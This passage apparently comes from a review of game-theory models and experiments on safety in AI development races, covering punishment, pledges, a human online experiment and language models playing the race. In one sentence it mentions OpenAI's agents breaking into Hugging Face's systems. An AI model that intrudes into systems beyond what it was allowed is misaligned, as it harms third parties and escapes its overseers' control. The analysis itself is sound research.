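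Hubs matter because each developer adds up its payoffs from all its races, which gives hubs large totals that smaller developers tend to copy. At a setback chance of 0.5, the total for an unsafe hub with 20 neighbours falls to 765 once they copy it, whereas a safe hub of the same size earns 1,020 once its neighbours do the same. Developers that compare the two hubs will copy the safe one. At a setback chance of 0.35, the totals are almost equal, at 994 for the unsafe hub and 1,020 for the safe one, which helps explain why the network makes little difference there (own calculations).

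When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of neighbours, the benefit largely disappeared. The result therefore depends on well-connected developers being able to win many separate prizes. That assumption may be reasonable for companies that compete in many markets, but not for a few laboratories racing towards a single decisive system.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In short races, this made the rest safer, and most of the effect came from the hubs. In long races, converting only the largest hub, or 0.1% of the population, usually made everyone safe. In the model, this is a loss where unsafe play would have earned more. When every developer was connected to every other, making 10% of them permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that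 regulators could focus on a few influential developers, though they would first need to know how developers are connected.

### Punishments, rewards and pledges

Developers may be able to police each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added safe developers that slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. The safe developer also loses some speed.

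Suppose both lose the same amount of speed, x. In a short race, punishers can displace unsafe developers when the setback chance is above about

1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

This formula corrects a misprint in the paper's version and simplifies it for a race with many steps. At s = 1.5 and x = 1, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.60. The punisher stops completely, and the unsafe developer still wins but moves at a third of its former speed. Punishment works here only because a later prize is worth less per round.

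When punishing a rival slows the punisher less, the punisher can win the race. If it gives up 0.3 of its speed to cut its rival's by 1, its own speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and the rival's from 1.5 to 0.5. Punishers can then spread even in the innovation region, where their success counts as over-regulation in the model.

A rewarding developer gives up some of its own speed to help a safe rival go faster, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. If the help adds 3 to the rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the helper's, rewarding developers can displace unsafe ones when the chance of a setback is above 0.44 (own calculation from the paper's formula). But safe developers that accept help without giving any do better still, so they replace the rewarding ones. Unsafe developers can then invade again, and the cycle repeats.

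Punishment usually reduces unsafe play more than rewards do, but rewards don't suppress unsafe play in the innovation region. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown, and punishment when it is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for an arrangement that would work without anyone having to estimate the risk first. Before a race, two developers can both pledge to be safe. Only a developer that breaks its pledge faces punishment, either from its rival or from an outside institution. The developers have five strategies:

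- Pledge, keep the pledge and punish a rival that breaks it.
- Pledge and keep the pledge, but leave punishment to others.
- Pledge and then play unsafe.
- Refuse to pledge and play unsafe.
- Refuse to pledge but play safe anyway.

Developers using either of the first two strategies play unsafe if their rival won't pledge, which gives others a reason to pledge. At a setback chance of 0.6, two developers that keep their pledges earn 51.0 each, minus any cost of pledging, while one that openly refuses earns 30.6 against either. At a setback chance of 0.2, refusing earns 61.2, so pledges don't spread (own calculations). Open refusal therefore prevails when risk is low, and pledges backed by punishment prevail in the lower part of the dilemma region. At higher risks, safe developers that don't pledge become the most common. If punishment is inefficient, some developers pledge and then cheat.

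The results are similar when an institution punishes the cheats. Han and colleagues add that pledges need less legal machinery than a windfall clause, because ordinary contracts could enforce them. Such contracts might work for companies under one legal system, but not for rival states. The pledges also depend on developers seeing each other's choices after every round, which is difficult if they can hide their internal progress.

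*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) presents a later evolutionary model that adds users and regulators. In this model, reliable regulators are indispensable, and they need either government rewards or a reputation to protect. The paper acknowledges that the model doesn't fully capture the race between companies.

### Imitation or strategic choice?

In a footnote to *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager object that this approach doesn't model developers' strategic choices and that it assumes natural selection can eliminate unsafe developers. They contrast it with models like their own, in which deploying a new technology always carries some risk and failures affect other players.

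The point about weeding out is only partly fair, because selection removes unsafe play in the compliance region but spreads it in the dilemma region, which is the problem Han and colleagues want regulators to solve. The more serious difficulty is that developers need to see many races to learn by imitation. At a setback chance of 0.6, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns about 151 per round 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. The model's developers respond to the average of 60.5, which they could observe only after many similar races. They would have no such record in a single race to transformative AI.

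Strategic developers who must always play safe or always play unsafe would often reach the same outcome as developers who imitate each other. In the short race, unsafe play is the best reply to both safe and unsafe rivals up to a setback chance of about 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, which is a quarter of the dilemma region, both playing safe is a Nash equilibrium, so strategic developers who trusted each other could avoid the unsafe outcome that imitation produces. Above 0.78, imitation is the more optimistic assumption because it leads to safety, while both playing unsafe remains a Nash equilibrium until the setback chance reaches about 0.98 (own calculations).

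The short list of strategies is a bigger problem than imitation. Suppose two developers always play safe and the setback chance is 0.9, well inside the compliance region. One of them could play unsafe in the last two rounds, finish in round 99 and take the whole prize, while facing only a 1.8% chance of a setback. Even a conditionally safe rival would respond too late. If the model allowed this strategy, others would copy it, and safety would unravel much as it does between equally capable developers in the original model (own calculation). The compliance region is therefore less secure than it looks, whether developers imitate each other or calculate their best strategy.

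There is still a case for modelling choices by imitation, because it doesn't require developers to know the setback chance or predict what their rivals will do. That may be realistic when nobody understands the technology well. Imitation also shows how a population might arrive at an outcome, which finding a Nash equilibrium doesn't. Cimpeanu and colleagues note that the copying formula can represent how people update their choices in laboratory experiments, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has since reported a laboratory experiment on the race itself.

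But the outcome may depend on the exact copying rule. Most work on imitation suggests that a strategy always dies out if another does better against every rival. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) argues that this result comes from the particular rules theorists took from biology. Other plausible rules favour a strategy because it is rare or common, and can let an inferior one survive. Under such a rule, some safe developers might survive in the dilemma region.

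In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption that setbacks are personal. They argue that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidents with their own weapons. But an AI failure can harm another company instead, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. And even if a developer is the first to suffer, others may suffer later.

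According to the review, existing models also concentrate on winner-takes-all races and neglect users, whose trust affects how fast companies can deploy AI. In the original model, detection costs an unsafe developer one round of income, but it could lose far more if customers abandoned it for good.

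## How people and language models play the race

In two experiments reported in 2026, researchers had people and language models play a shortened form of the race in *To regulate or not*. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online to play it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Han worked on both studies.

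### The rules and a nine-round race

Two players take the role of companies. In each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Each round also pays a small amount:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it ends with a probability of 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The player with more steps at the end wins a prize of 100. If the two players are tied, each gets 50.

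Only a player that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is

maximum risk × Unsafe rounds / all rounds.

Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and the race happens to last nine rounds (own calculation):

| Rounds | Player A | Player B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safe | Safe | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 9.6 | 2.4 |
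| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 12 steps | 10.5 steps | 16.2 | 10.8 |

A wins, which brings its total to 116.2. It played Unsafe in six of the nine rounds, so its chance of a setback is 0.6 × 6/9 = 40%, and its expected payoff is 69.7. B played Unsafe three times but is certain to keep its 10.8.

A took more risk than it needed to. If it had played Safe in two of the four rounds in which only A played Unsafe, it would still have won by half a step. Its chance of a setback would have been 27%, and its expected payoff would have been 83.2.

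Two players who always play Safe get 59 each in a nine-round race. Two who always play Unsafe get 68 each before accounting for setbacks, or an expected 61.2, 27.2 and 6.8 at maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. Both players therefore do far better by always playing Safe at the two higher risk levels. But a player can beat a rival that always plays Safe by making a single Unsafe move, which gives an expected 103 at a maximum risk of 60% (own calculation).

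### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time. Before each choice, players could see both sides' previous moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The groups differed only in the maximum risk.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
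|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers had preregistered the comparison between the 60% and 90% risk levels, expecting safer play at the higher risk, but found no difference. They added the 10% group later. This group played Unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison, but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and allowed for members of a pair influencing each other.

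The prize was worth only £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect 14p each from a nine-round race, compared with £1.18 each for two who always chose Safe (own calculation). Participants may not have thought hard about a difference of about a pound. Participants also read in the instructions that they were "competing for technological supremacy", which may have encouraged them to race.

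The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70% (own calculation from the regression). This may overstate how strongly people reacted from round to round, because some pairs may have settled into a habit of playing Unsafe. In a second regression, which gave each pair its own baseline, the estimate was less than half as large as in the comparable main regression and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

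The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for a player one step behind as for a level player. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. That could be because people who like playing Unsafe are the ones who get ahead. The researchers describe these results about moves and positions as exploratory and don't claim to show cause and effect.

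Participants' attitudes to risk didn't help predict how they played. Before the race, they chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found almost no correlation between this choice and Unsafe play (−0.015).

### Does the imitation model fit?

Fernández Domingos and Han compared these results with an evolutionary model like the one in *To regulate or not*. They kept its three strategies and added a fourth, which plays Unsafe first and then copies the rival's last move, because many participants had started with Unsafe.

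With strong imitation, the model as reconstructed by Pham and colleagues predicts that Unsafe play will make up 99% of choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. At 90%, the strategy that plays Safe first and then copies its rival takes over. Against an Unsafe rival it stays half a step behind, so it loses the prize but can't suffer a setback. Over nine rounds it keeps a payoff of 16.6, while matching the rival from the start would give an expected 6.8 (own calculation).

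People changed their behaviour much less. To fit their choices, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak and have players switch strategy at random 5% of the time. At the imitation strength that fits best, a player has a 62% chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 more, not far from the 50% of a coin toss. If all four strategies were equally common, half of all choices in a nine-round race would be Unsafe (own calculations). A model with this much randomness will come fairly close to 56% whatever drives people's choices, so the fit is weak evidence that people learn by imitation.

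### How language models played

Pham and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54%, and the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Opus 5 (33%), Sonnet 5 (22%) and GPT-5-nano (17%) chose Unsafe less often than people did.

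The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table covers the five models for which Pham and colleagues give full figures, based on ten races per model at each risk level.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
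| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it almost never did so at 60% either. At each level, it nearly always made the choice that earns two copies more if both make it every time (own calculation). But these results come from play against a copy, so they don't show how safe a model would be against a different one. A model that always plays Safe gets 59 against itself but only 5.4 against a rival that always plays Unsafe.

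On average, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did. But while the rival's last move was by far the most useful fact for predicting a person's next choice, it was the least useful of the five that Pham and colleagues tried for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did, but the rival's last move was about as useful for predicting its next choice as for predicting a person's.

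Pham and colleagues also grouped players by their moves and positions in the first five rounds, and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while all of Opus 5's races and 93% of Sonnet 5's fell into two, both beginning with mutual Safe play. People's greater variety is not very surprising, because 340 different people took part, whereas each model answered the same kind of prompt many times. A closer comparison would have one person play the race 60 times.

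It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22%. Its choices also depended on the story around the game. It never played Unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time when the prompt told a different story with the same rules.

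Instructions had an even larger effect. In one test, the prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a real company, a board, staff and regulators can all resist what an executive wants, so these results are better evidence about how models follow instructions than about how AI companies would behave.

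### Races with three to five models

Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five copies of the two OpenAI models.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. However, adding players also changes the payoffs, because they share a market of fixed size while the cost of safety stays the same. If all players choose Safe, each earns 0.33 per round with three players, nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. The maximum risk has to exceed 13% with two players, and 33% with five, before mutual Safe play earns more than mutual Unsafe play (own calculations). The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having more rivals from the effect of making safety less profitable. Researchers could separate them by enlarging the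 market and the prize in proportion to the number of players.

When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt called for boldness, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the human results, that frequent Unsafe play puts a player in the lead. Position made little difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe.

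### An experiment that would vary what players see

Both experiments provide some evidence of how players respond to what they see. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each developer holds back when the danger is moderate because racing would lead its rival to start racing too. People tended to choose Unsafe after a rival chose it, so such a threat may be believable. But they were much less sensitive to the size of the risk than the calculating developers in the original model would be.

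Neither study shows what happens when developers can't see each other, because every player saw the rival's progress and past choices. To find out, researchers could assign pairs at random to three versions of the same game:

- Shown: players see everything, as they do now.
- Delayed: information about the rival arrives three rounds late.
- Hidden: players learn nothing about the rival until the race ends.

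To hide a rival's moves, the researchers would have to delay or hide round payoffs as well as the progress display, because a player's own earnings reveal what the rival did. A Safe player that earns 0.6 knows at once that its rival played Unsafe. The researchers also couldn't show progress while hiding past choices, because each Unsafe move adds exactly half a step. Giving players different, secret speeds would keep progress from revealing choices, but it would also introduce the differences in capability that the original model is about.

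Earlier experiments suggest that players will be less safe if they learn about each other late. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), people played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. When they could change their choice at any moment, the typical pair cooperated about 90% of the time in most versions. When they could change it only eight times, they cooperated less than half as much. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) reports that people in earlier experiments usually cooperated more when they could see more of a partner's past actions, though partners changed in that setting. Theoretical work also supports the prediction. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* that a race can continue because news that a rival has stopped arrives slowly, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes pacing harder.

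But hiding moves could also make players act more safely. A player that can't see an Unsafe move can't respond with one of its own, and a player that doesn't know it is behind has no particular reason to catch up. In the original model, too, developers are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

First-round choices would help to separate these effects. Players have not yet seen each other's moves, so a difference between the versions could come only from what they expect. If people open with Unsafe more often when moves are hidden, fear of retaliation probably restrains them when moves are visible. Differences that appear only in later rounds would suggest that people are reacting to what they see.

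If the game is used exactly as it is, a rival's response can fail to deter unsafe play. Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and a player faces the harshest possible rival, one that plays Safe until it sees an Unsafe move and then plays Unsafe forever. If the player plays Safe for four rounds and Unsafe from then on, the rival sees the switch but can never catch up, so the player always finishes half a step ahead. The player's expected payoff is 81, compared with 59 for staying Safe. If the game included some luck, so that a half-step lead won only 56% of the time, the same strategy would be worth 52, and a rival's response could deter it (own calculations). Researchers could run both versions, since real people may be deterred even when a calculating player wouldn't be.

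Experiments could also give one randomly chosen player a head start of half a step. That would test whether falling behind causes Unsafe play, because chance would decide who started behind, rather than the players' own careful choices.

The test would need about 120 pairs in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han had between 49 and 70 pairs in each group. The estimate (own calculation) assumes that participants vary as much as theirs did, allows for three comparisons, and counts each pair as a single observation.

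In a further version, the winner's setback could wipe out both players' earnings, as a disaster does in the original model. A player could then no longer keep its own small earnings by letting a reckless rival win. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player that stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival would expect to earn 1.7 over nine rounds, instead of the 16.6 it keeps now (own calculation). People might also be more careful because they don't want to hurt somebody else, a motive that neither experiment could detect.
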